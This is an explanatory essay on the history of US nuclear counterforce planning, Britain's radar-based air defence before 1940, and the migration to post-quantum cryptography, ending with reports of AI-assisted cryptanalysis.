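In 1972 the United States largely gave up the other method of limiting damage, intercepting missiles in flight. McNamara had argued that any defence would only encourage the other side to build more missiles. Nixon accepted much the same reasoning when he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each. The treaty did not stop either country from aiming at the other's missiles.

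### Smaller attacks on the same targets

Nixon and Kissinger heard their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, and thought the options were too large for any president to use. Kissinger later called the plan the "horror strategy" and spent five years pressing for smaller attack options. The Joint Chiefs replied in 1969 that the SIOP was fine and that changing it would weaken it. A Pentagon study also found that the main command centres could not survive long enough to run a limited nuclear war.

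In January 1974 Nixon ordered the Pentagon to prepare a wide range of limited options, meant to end a war early and with as little destruction as possible. Civilian instructions to commanders followed in April. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes them among the period's core documents. The instructions called for limited, regional and selected attacks, but were specific only about the larger ones. Soviet nuclear forces remained a key target of the major attacks, along with about 70 per cent of the industry that supported the war effort. The new war plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976.

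Officials doubted that the smaller attacks would work as intended. General John Meyer, then head of SAC, thought the Soviet Union would not regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. The CIA reported in August 1974 that Soviet leaders were less likely to adopt limited strikes between the two countries' homelands than within Europe. Even Kissinger complained that many of the new options were "too timid", according to a memo described in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?*. He thought a very small strike might persuade the enemy to keep fighting.

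President Carter took office in 1977 favouring restraint, but within about a year his administration supported counterforce. In July 1980 he approved the countervailing strategy of his defence secretary, Harold Brown. It called for attacking Soviet military forces and political control while holding back a large reserve. Brown described assured destruction as the "bedrock" of deterrence and said the strategy departed less from earlier doctrine than people claimed.

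The United States did not yet have the weapons these plans required. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft found that only 550 American land-based missiles were relatively accurate. Even those could threaten only a small share of the Soviet Union's hardened targets, such as missile silos built to withstand a nearby explosion. The commission thought Soviet missiles could probably destroy almost all the American silos. The more accurate American MX missile entered service only in 1986.

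### Why the targets stayed on the list

The Air Force had good reasons to defend counterforce. In 1959 the Navy argued that submarines able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet cities would be almost enough to deter an attack. Relying on them would have left much less for bombers and land-based missiles to do. The Air Force won control of planning the next year, when the head of SAC also became director of the staff that chose targets for both services. This helps explain why the pattern set by SIOP-63 lasted so long, but not why Kissinger, Schlesinger and Brown, all civilians, asked for new ways to attack Soviet forces while generals doubted that the plans would work.

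The need to defend allies gave civilian officials a stronger reason to plan these attacks. NATO expected to lose a conventional war in Western Europe unless the United States used nuclear weapons first. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities, a threat to start an all-out war over West Germany became hard to believe. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, said that threatening to destroy an opponent's cities when it had not attacked American ones had a credibility "close to zero" in most circumstances. Threatening to attack military targets first seemed more believable. But in 1962 European governments, especially the French, objected to McNamara's new policy of attacking military targets because they wanted any Soviet attack to bring automatic, full retaliation.

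The need to protect allies also changed the purpose of counterforce. SIOP-63 had rested on the hope of fighting a nuclear war with less damage. By 1974 officials were defending strikes on military targets mainly as a way to make threats believable and to stop a war before it spread. Nuclear planners had largely kept their means and changed their aim, the reverse of what the bomber commanders of 1943 had done.

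Strategists and officials repeatedly objected to attacking cities on moral grounds. In 1969 Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute research centre, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to form the acronym MAD. He objected to a system that would, by design, kill millions of innocent people if it failed. Kissinger said in 1973 that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality". Lawyers also had reason to prefer military targets, because the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.

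These objections probably influenced speeches more than war plans. Kissinger told Nixon in January 1974 that the major attacks would aim at Soviet military, economic and political structures instead of the "wholesale destruction" of forces, people and industry. Burr notes that Kissinger never explained how to destroy a country's economic structure without killing its people. Opponents of counterforce could make the moral argument too. In 2005 McNamara called American nuclear policy "immoral, illegal, militarily unnecessary, and dreadfully dangerous".

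Secrecy kept officials from checking whether the plans followed their instructions. After Kissinger visited SAC's headquarters in March 1970, its commander reported that the briefers had deliberately left out certain aspects of the SIOP. In the *Book Review Roundtable* that Mahnken introduced, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that General Lee Butler and Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, discovered a problem in the 1980s with the president's option to spare Soviet cities. The attack would have destroyed the cities anyway because of how the targeting staff had defined "city." The staff had not told the Pentagon's civilian leaders or the White House about this.

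This is the best evidence that a written policy could differ from the operational plan for years without a president knowing. But secrecy explains that gap better than it explains counterforce, because presidents themselves asked for attacks on military targets. The officers who withheld the details from them mostly kept the attacks larger than the presidents had asked for.

### Did leaders think the stalemate would last?

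Many political scientists saw this record as irrational. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, once both sides have second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, neither can win a nuclear war, so more weapons bring no advantage and arms races should end. When the United States kept building weapons to destroy Soviet ones, these theorists usually blamed the armed services and their political allies.

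Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, argues that American leaders competed because they thought it served their interests. He examined some 20,000 pages of archival documents, mostly from 1969 to 1979. In his account, leaders accepted that neither side could then win a nuclear war, but doubted this would last. New technology might make one side's forces vulnerable, and they could not be sure that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war was unwinnable. The United States could also gain from competing without escaping the stalemate, for example by reassuring allies and forcing the Soviet Union to spend money protecting its weapons.

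Some of Green's evidence suggests the stalemate was weaker than outsiders knew. A former senior intelligence official told him and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine then at sea. In 1976 the State Department estimated that, once the United States had the MX missile, an American first strike in the mid-1980s would destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads. The department called this close to a disarming strike. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so hundreds would have been left. Green concludes that the United States never escaped the stalemate, though he thinks it came close.

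The political scientist Charles Glaser, who helped to develop the theory that Green attacks, replies in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues. He accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than he had thought, and that his theory may need qualifying. But he points out that the officials Green quotes rarely discussed how many Soviet weapons would survive an American attack, which is odd if leaders were trying to escape the stalemate. They favoured accurate missiles because the United States was good at making them and because they could hit Soviet forces.

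Green answers that leaders had little time, that the most important facts about submarines were too secret for most briefing papers, and that Congress would have stopped an openly stated plan to disarm the Soviet Union. He also finds little evidence that generals imposed counterforce on presidents. Under Carter, the Air Force was willing to give up almost all its ability to hit hardened targets to keep the B-1 bomber.

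His first reply is only partly convincing, because it attributes the lack of evidence to missing documents. The second is stronger, because Glaser himself concedes that civilian support for counterforce "remains a puzzle" and that the armed services cannot be the whole explanation. Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer, notes that the officials Green studied never explained why a better arsenal would make Soviet leaders back down if they could still destroy a handful of American cities.

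Robert Jervis, the best-known theorist of the nuclear revolution, argued in 1989 that mutual assured destruction (MAD) was "a fact, not a policy", meaning that leaders could not escape it by adopting a different war plan. Looking back in the *Book Review Roundtable* that Gavin introduced, he concedes that American leaders "never were comfortable with MAD" and that their hope of escaping it was stronger than he had realised. He also concedes that he was wrong to assume Soviet forces were secure. He thinks presidents felt a duty to bring the country through a nuclear war as well as possible if one came, however unlikely that was. A president who dismissed the effort as pointless, as a theorist could, might seem irresponsible.

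Jervis still defends the theory on what he considers the central point, that leaders on both sides behaved in crises as if any nuclear war would be a disaster, even though they bought weapons as if a relative advantage mattered. He cites the 1985 joint statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He admits a possible exception in the Reagan administration's provocative military operations near the Soviet Union, which may have reflected confidence in American nuclear superiority, but the relevant documents are still secret.

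Jervis better explains how leaders behaved in crises, while Green better explains what they bought and planned. They still disagree about whether counterforce brought any benefit, which depends on how it affected Soviet leaders. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that Soviet generals and defence officials said they had consistently feared an American first strike during a crisis. Green would expect such fear to make Soviet leaders more cautious, but it could also have tempted them to launch on a false alarm.

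Sagan gives an example of counterforce making an accident less likely. American skill at finding submarines pushed Soviet submarines back towards their own coast, which gave the United States more warning of a missile attack from the sea. Green agrees that this could happen in principle but notes that the older Soviet submarines that most threatened American bombers and command posts never stopped patrolling.

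## Did technology later restore the premise of counterforce?

Technology has partly restored the premise of counterforce. American missiles can now hit almost any silo, and sensors can find some weapons that once seemed impossible to locate. A disarming strike on a small arsenal such as North Korea's therefore looks far more feasible than any disarming strike did in the 1970s. Whether one could work against Russia or China is still in dispute, and China's nuclear build-up is making a successful strike on its arsenal harder.

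The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that technology has restored the premise of counterforce. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they agree that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could disarm the other, because each had too many weapons of too many kinds and guidance was too poor. In 2006 they took the models that Cold War analysts had used to demonstrate this stalemate and applied them to an American first strike on Russia, which they chose as the hardest case. The results suggested that the strike could destroy Russia's whole arsenal.

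In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article, Lieber and Press describe three ways to protect nuclear weapons. A country can harden them, for example in reinforced silos. It can conceal them by moving and hiding them, or it can build so many that some will survive. They argue that accuracy defeats hardening and remote sensing increasingly defeats concealment, while arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced the safety that came from numbers.

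### What accuracy does to a silo

The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a hardened target is

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ M)²)

where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and M is the median miss distance. Half of all warheads land closer to the target than M. If the two distances are equal, the warhead therefore has a 50 per cent chance. With a lethal radius of 200 metres, the formula gives:

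| Median miss distance | R ÷ M | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 0.5 | 16% |
| 200 metres | 1 | 50% |
| 100 metres | 2 | 94% |
| 50 metres | 4 | 99.998% |

Increasing a warhead's yield also helps, but much less than improving its accuracy. The blast spreads in three dimensions, so the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, and doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Since the formula depends only on the ratio of lethal radius to miss distance, halving the miss distance has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful. For a 100-kiloton warhead with a lethal radius of 200 metres, cutting the miss distance from 200 metres to 100 does as much good as raising the yield to 800 kilotons.

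Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about 90 per cent by 2017. In the formula, that increase requires R ÷ M to grow about fivefold. If accuracy had stayed the same, this would have required a warhead about 120 times as powerful.

This conversion is rough because some weapons fail for reasons unrelated to aim. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that in Lieber and Press's model, about a quarter of American land-based missiles in 1985 and virtually all submarine missiles would have missed a silo. In the same model, current missiles fail only when they malfunction.

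Greater accuracy makes it easier to send two warheads at one silo. Planners used to worry that the first explosion would destroy or deflect the second warhead, an effect known as fratricide. If every warhead that works also hits, the first either destroys the silo or fails on the way, leaving the second a clear path. Sending two warheads at each of 200 silos, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, would leave about two silos standing, compared with about 166 using the 1985 figure.

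Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads and explode them high enough to produce little fallout. Lieber and Press think this could greatly reduce civilian deaths, which would remove one of the strongest Cold War objections to attacking silos. They do not think conventional bombs can replace nuclear ones in these attacks. The most powerful American conventional bomb they discuss explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, compared with roughly 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon, so it has to hit the target directly. Ludvik suspects that conventional weapons may be the greater threat to nuclear forces in the long run, because leaders who considered attacking a rival's nuclear weapons in past crises strongly preferred to do so without using nuclear weapons themselves.

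### Following submarines and mobile missiles

Most Cold War analysts thought submarines were safe from a first strike. The physicist Richard Garwin found it "inconceivable" that one navy could secretly follow another's whole fleet of missile submarines for long. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) presents evidence from declassified histories and former officials that the US Navy often managed something close to this, and describes how it did so.

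Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to sail into the Atlantic, passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between and stay trapped in it, so the microphones could pick up a submarine hundreds of miles away. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but it told American attack submarines and patrol aircraft where to look. An attack submarine might then follow its target for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times.

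The Soviet Union replied in the 1970s with the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect submarines there, and sound did not travel as far in the shallow water. The US Navy then built ships that towed long lines of microphones, and sensors it could quickly lay on the approaches to Soviet bases. It reportedly also tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number. He felt sure it could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice.

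The evidence about land-based missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile long-range missile, in 1985. That July, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified NSA history, the requirement was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. The launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. Long and Green argue that these crews probably used their radios often enough for the NSA to learn their habits. The missile weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. In 1988 an Air Force analysis found that crews could re-aim ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. The Pentagon also funded a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

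How well all this worked is still secret. The NSA history has two pages on mobile missiles, and censors blacked out both. Long and Green's case on submarines is much stronger because several former officials and published histories support it.

### What could still defeat a first strike

Sceptics often cite the Gulf War of 1991, in which the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that nobody had mapped the Iraqi hiding places beforehand, that the Iraqis used landlines and couriers, and that aircraft with conventional bombs are slower and need a more exact position than nuclear missiles. Any country could use couriers as the Iraqis did, which supports the sceptics, but Long and Green think few would, because a government that cannot reach its launchers quickly cannot easily control them or order them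 to retaliate.

A rough calculation shows that an attacker needs far fewer warheads to destroy a mobile launcher if it knows where the launcher can go. If the launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour and the warhead takes half an hour to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point. If a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, covering that circle takes at least (20 ÷ 3)², or about 44, warheads. If the attacker knows that the launcher must stay on one road, it has only 40 kilometres of road to cover and needs about seven. Faster detection and better maps reduce these numbers, while better missile accuracy hardly changes them.

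Lieber and Press think that drones, radar satellites and ground sensors have made detecting nuclear forces much easier since 1991. Ludvik accepts the trend but doubts that they have shown how far it has gone. Their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War, because current capabilities are secret. They admit in a footnote that their study of how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads does not carry over to Russia or China, because those countries are much bigger.

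Decoys are a cheap way to use up an attacker's warheads. If a country with 100 missiles builds 300 silos, the attacker has to hit all 300 unless it knows which ones hold missiles.

Even without decoys, a strike has to be almost perfect. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, two warheads aimed at the same silo will destroy it 99 per cent of the time. The chance of destroying all 200 silos is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. On average two missiles survive, which may be enough to destroy two cities, or more if each carries several warheads. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a flaw in the guidance software could spoil hundreds of warheads at once, and no country can rehearse the whole attack. The defender might also launch its missiles on warning, before the warheads arrive.

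Finally, the other side can build more weapons. Lieber and Press concede that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. They therefore see danger in further arms cuts, which would leave an attacker with fewer targets while its sensors and conventional weapons kept improving. Countries that fear a first strike have the same reason to expand their arsenals.

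### Does this clear the Cold War planners?

Some Cold War critics dismissed counterforce because they wrongly believed that nobody could find Soviet submarines. The planners knew otherwise but could not correct them without giving away the secret.

But insiders also judged that counterforce would fail. The 1971 report for Kissinger's committee drew on a study by the Joint Chiefs, whose members included the head of the Navy. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date. They note that during the 1960s the Soviet Union put many more missiles into hardened silos and cut their launch time from hours to minutes. In 1985 an American submarine warhead still had only a 9 per cent chance against such a silo, and the 50 to 75 per cent requirement could have left a quarter to a half of the mobile missiles intact. Accurate submarine missiles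 and much smaller arsenals came only around the end of the Cold War or later.

The planners were therefore slow by the standard of their own studies, but they had good reason to doubt that the premise was gone for good. Poor accuracy was an engineering problem that could be solved, like the leaky breeches and fragile mechanisms that put the US Army off breech-loading guns in the 1840s. It was reasonable to keep working on accuracy and submarine tracking after 1971, but harder to justify a war plan that depended on that work having already succeeded. Secrecy also protected weak arguments along with strong ones, since a planner without a good answer could imply that he had one but that it was classified.

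### Two nuclear rivals and the 2026 review

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Congress has also taken steps towards a larger force, paying to open more missile tubes on submarines and telling the Pentagon to plan for putting extra warheads on Minuteman missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

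Supporters of a larger force argue that the United States may have to fight Russia and China together or one after the other, and needs enough weapons for targets in both. Opponents expect both rivals to respond by building more weapons. The Biden administration left the decision to its successor. *U.S. Future Options for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Ibrahim, Long and Ford, 2026) lays out four options, which differ in whether changes come soon or later and are comprehensive or selective. Long, one of the editors, worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff after writing about submarines with Green.

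If planners pursuing damage limitation assign two warheads to each silo, every new Chinese silo requires two more American warheads. The number needed has no ceiling, the same problem McNamara faced with the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts that the United States will soon have too few strategic forces to meet the traditional requirement.

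The Pentagon announced a review of nuclear strategy in March 2026, in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review like the one the Biden administration completed in 2022. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed it in Omaha on 5 August. That day NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites the same report as saying that Colby did not necessarily want to eliminate the damage-limitation requirement.

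Colby said little about strategic forces in public, but he said of China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". This came close to admitting that the United States and China are each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, which American governments have traditionally refused to admit. He wanted limited options proportionate to the American stakes in a regional war, because a president might refuse to order anything larger. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports that he considers such a war a greater danger than a surprise mass attack. Schlesinger made much the same case for smaller attacks in 1974, but his plans kept Soviet nuclear forces among the main targets.

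The officials' remarks suggest that the limited options would mean more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Members of Congress who want nuclear superiority object that limited threats are believable only if the United States would also win at the next level of escalation, since otherwise the enemy can escalate. A congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with Trump's stated position. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns against nuclear build-ups, supports moving away from damage limitation, which it argues has driven up nuclear forces for decades and gives rivals a reason to launch early in a crisis. But it strongly opposes adding tactical weapons. If China keeps adding launchers, the number of weapons on each side supports Colby's position better than that of his congressional critics, though nobody knows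 whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026. *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) describes the strategy as classified, so the public may never see the full text. On 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans for tactical weapons. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) is headlined as if the strategy were settled, but the senators were responding to reported plans.

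Colby and Correll also said that declared policy would stay the same. If the review reduces the role of damage limitation, the change will appear first in secret instructions to the forces and in what the Pentagon buys. McNamara instead changed declared policy by announcing assured destruction, but left Soviet nuclear forces at the top of the target list.

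## Have security institutions ever revised a doctrine before failure forced them to?

Britain built a working defence against bombers before an enemy had tested it, and American agencies began replacing their public-key cryptography before anyone had a machine that could break it. But the Royal Air Force (RAF) went on trusting its own bombers to get past enemy fighters, and the American agencies have still not finished the replacement eleven years after starting it.

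### Why the bomber got through

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He concluded that the only defence was to bomb the enemy's cities faster than the enemy bombed Britain's. The Air Staff, the RAF's planning officers, had thought much the same since the 1920s. In 1923 the government approved a home air force of 394 bombers and 204 fighters.

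This doctrine assumed that fighters could not find bombers in time, which was largely true in 1932. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour took 15 minutes to cover the 50 miles from the coast to London. A fighter needed much of that time to take off and climb, and its pilot then had to find the bomber. Engineers had built large concrete mirrors on the south coast to pick up engine noise, but these gave only a few minutes' extra warning, and that warning shrank as aircraft got faster.

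In 1934 A. P. Rowe, a civilian in the Air Ministry's scientific research office, read the ministry's files on air defence and warned that Britain would probably lose any war in the next ten years unless scientists found a new way to strengthen its air defences. His director, Harry Wimperis, persuaded the ministry to appoint a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist who had been a test pilot in the First World War. The committee first met on 28 January 1935.

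Wimperis had also asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a "death ray" was possible. Watson-Watt's assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it would need far too much power, but that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of the RAF's research, wanted a demonstration before he would pay for development.

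On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins parked a van with a receiver in a field near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry. They adjusted the receiver to cancel the signal coming straight from the transmitter, so that any reflection would show up on a screen. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth overhead, and they detected it up to about eight miles away. The test showed that an aircraft produced a detectable echo, though not where the aircraft was or how high it was flying. Dowding supported the project from then on.

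### Building a system around radar

Watson-Watt's team could detect aircraft at about 40 miles by the end of that summer, and in December 1935 the Treasury agreed to pay for five stations to cover the approaches to London. But in the exercises of September 1936 the equipment did so badly that Tizard threatened to advise against building more stations. By the following April the team had fixed the worst faults, and in August 1937 the government approved a chain of about 20 stations.

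From the summer of 1936, before the radar equipment was ready, Tizard had the RAF practise interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, with controllers receiving the kind of position reports that radar was supposed to provide. The controllers needed a quick way to choose a fighter's course, and Tizard suggested one they could judge by eye. If the bomber's course makes an angle of 40 degrees with the line between the two aircraft, the fighter should fly at 40 degrees to that line from its own end. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft of equal speed reach the meeting point together, and a faster fighter arrives first.

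The RAF had a method before it had working radar. The US Navy, by contrast, had carriers for about two decades before it agreed on how several of them should fight together.

On 14 July 1936 the RAF split its home force into separate commands for bombers and fighters, and Dowding took over Fighter Command. He spent the next four years connecting its parts. The radar stations faced out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked raids by eye and ear once they crossed the coast. Exercises showed that neighbouring stations often reported the same aircraft in different places, so Dowding's headquarters set up a "filter room", where staff compared the reports and passed on a single track. Controllers at the airfields then directed pilots by radio. German radar sets in 1939 were at least as good as the British ones, but the Luftwaffe had not built a comparable system around them.

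### The Cabinet overrules the Air Staff

The Air Staff still wanted a force made up mostly of bombers after the development of radar. In October 1937 it proposed a home force with 1,442 bombers and 532 fighters, a higher proportion of bombers than in 1923. Thomas Inskip, the minister reviewing defence spending, argued in December that the RAF needed to stop Germany from knocking Britain out, not to knock Germany out early in a war. Britain could then win a long war with its larger resources. Fighters were also much cheaper than bombers. Lord Swinton, the air minister, and the Air Staff objected, but the Cabinet sided with Inskip on 22 December.

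| Plan for the home air force | Bombers | Fighters | Bombers per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 394 | 204 | 1.9 |
| October 1937, before Inskip's review | 1,442 | 532 | 2.7 |
| January 1938, the Air Staff's reply | 1,360 | 532 | 2.6 |
| April 1938 | 1,352 | 608 | 2.2 |
| November 1938, after the Munich crisis | 1,360 | 800 | 1.7 |

The Air Staff first responded to the Cabinet by cutting some bombers but adding no front-line fighters. The balance shifted further toward fighters only after Germany took over Austria in March 1938, and again after that autumn's crisis over Czechoslovakia. Even then, Britain planned to have many more bombers than fighters.

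Both civilians and airmen contributed to this change. Inskip wanted to save money, but without radar his cheaper air force would have been poor value. He could make his case only because Dowding, an airman, and scientists working for the Air Ministry had spent nearly three years showing that interception could work.

The Cabinet's decision came two years and ten months after the Daventry test, a slightly longer lag than the US Navy's in changing its written doctrine after Taranto. Britain started early enough to make the change before the war began, but only narrowly. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, radar covered little more than the Thames estuary, and most fighter squadrons still flew biplanes.

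Fighter Command defeated the German daylight attacks in the summer of 1940. It could do much less at night, when its controllers could not bring a pilot close enough to see a bomber, and German night raids over the following months killed more than 40,000 civilians. The RAF also failed to apply the lesson to its own bombers. On 18 December 1939 it sent 22 Wellingtons in daylight, without escorts, towards the German naval base at Wilhelmshaven. German radar detected them, and the RAF lost 12. It moved its heavy bombers to night raids only after such losses.

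### Messages recorded now, read later

RSA and most other public-key cryptography depend on the premise that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. Ordinary computers can multiply the primes instantly, but nobody has a practical way to factor a 2,048-bit product. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of finding a secret number that links two points on a curve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

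No such machine exists, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and keep them until one does. Michele Mosca, another mathematician, put the resulting deadline into a formula. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cryptography takes y years and the machine arrives in z years, some secrets will leak if

x + y > z.

If an agency finishes replacing its cryptography in 2035 and its secrets must last 25 years, the last messages it sends under the old system must stay secret until 2060. A machine built in 2050 that can break the old system could expose those messages ten years too early. Agencies can usually replace digital signatures after encryption, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature that a computer has already checked.

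In August 2015 the NSA announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and it advised government suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to save their money for the next change. The agency had promoted elliptic curves for a decade, and the best quantum computers then had only about ten qubits. Some cryptographers wondered, understandably after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, whether the NSA knew of a secret weakness in elliptic curves. A simpler explanation is that the NSA protects secrets that must last for decades, on equipment that takes decades to replace.

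Estimates of the machine's size have since fallen sharply. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives the number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key as a billion in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, the estimate fell to a million in 2025 and 100,000 in February 2026, and a later result from the company Oratomic put it at 10,000. These estimates assume different kinds of hardware, so they do not form a single trend, and an array of 10,000 qubits is not yet a computer that can run the attack, but a plan based on the 2012 figure would have greatly overestimated the machine needed.

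### The competition and the deadlines

In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements for the public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break, and to attack each other's proposals. It accepted 69 proposals for evaluation. The attacks were the most useful part. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core.

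NIST finished its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, so a breakthrough against lattices would not break all three.

| What must change | Deadline | Who set it |
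|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | NSA |
| Key agreement in the most important civilian federal systems | End of 2030 | Executive order, June 2026 |
| Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 | Executive order, June 2026 |
| RSA-2048 and others of similar strength: discouraged | After 2030 | NIST draft |
| All the vulnerable public-key algorithms: forbidden | After 2035 | NIST draft |

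The June order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets dates only for "high value" and "high impact" systems, and includes a plan to hold contractors to the new standards by the end of 2030. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) overstates this when it says the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The 2035 target comes from a 2022 presidential memorandum (Mondaq, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), and Encryption Consulting reports that the White House budget office has kept it for the full migration. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* still lists the agency's own timetable, from November 2024, as a draft.

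Web encryption has changed faster than these dates require. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, found post-quantum key agreement in about 2 per cent of connections in early 2024. By late October 2025 the method protected just over half of the company's traffic from human visitors. Cloudflare had already enabled it on customers' sites, so the figure mainly reflects how many visitors had up-to-date browsers and probably overstates the change elsewhere. Still, a few browser makers achieved this by changing a default setting. In the 1990s the same dependence on defaults left most people with 40-bit keys.

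The migration of signatures has hardly begun. In late 2025 no public certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, was issuing post-quantum certificates to ordinary sites. One reason is that the new signatures are larger. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, gives 2,420 bytes for a signature with the smallest version of ML-DSA, while a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64. Every device that checks signatures must also support the new method before anyone can safely drop the old one. The White House estimated in 2024 that the federal civilian migration would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, and two years later the June order still directed agencies to name someone to lead it.

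### AI tests the old keys and the new ones

The retirement of 1024-bit RSA keys is a completed example of early change. NIST stopped approving them for new signatures after 2013, although nobody had publicly factored one, because it expected computing to catch up. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September 2026, the second record in 16 days.

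In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA with less computation. One forges signatures and the other factors keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents cut the computation by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries. That reduction is equivalent to shortening a secret key by slightly less than two bits, so the advance was modest. 2048-bit keys remain secure. Anyone who had followed the standards had nothing to replace, though old equipment still uses the shorter keys.

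AI has also raised doubts about the replacements. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, the company published research that weakens some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research included no practical attack, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards' long-term security. NIST (2026) replied three days later that it remained confident in the standards.

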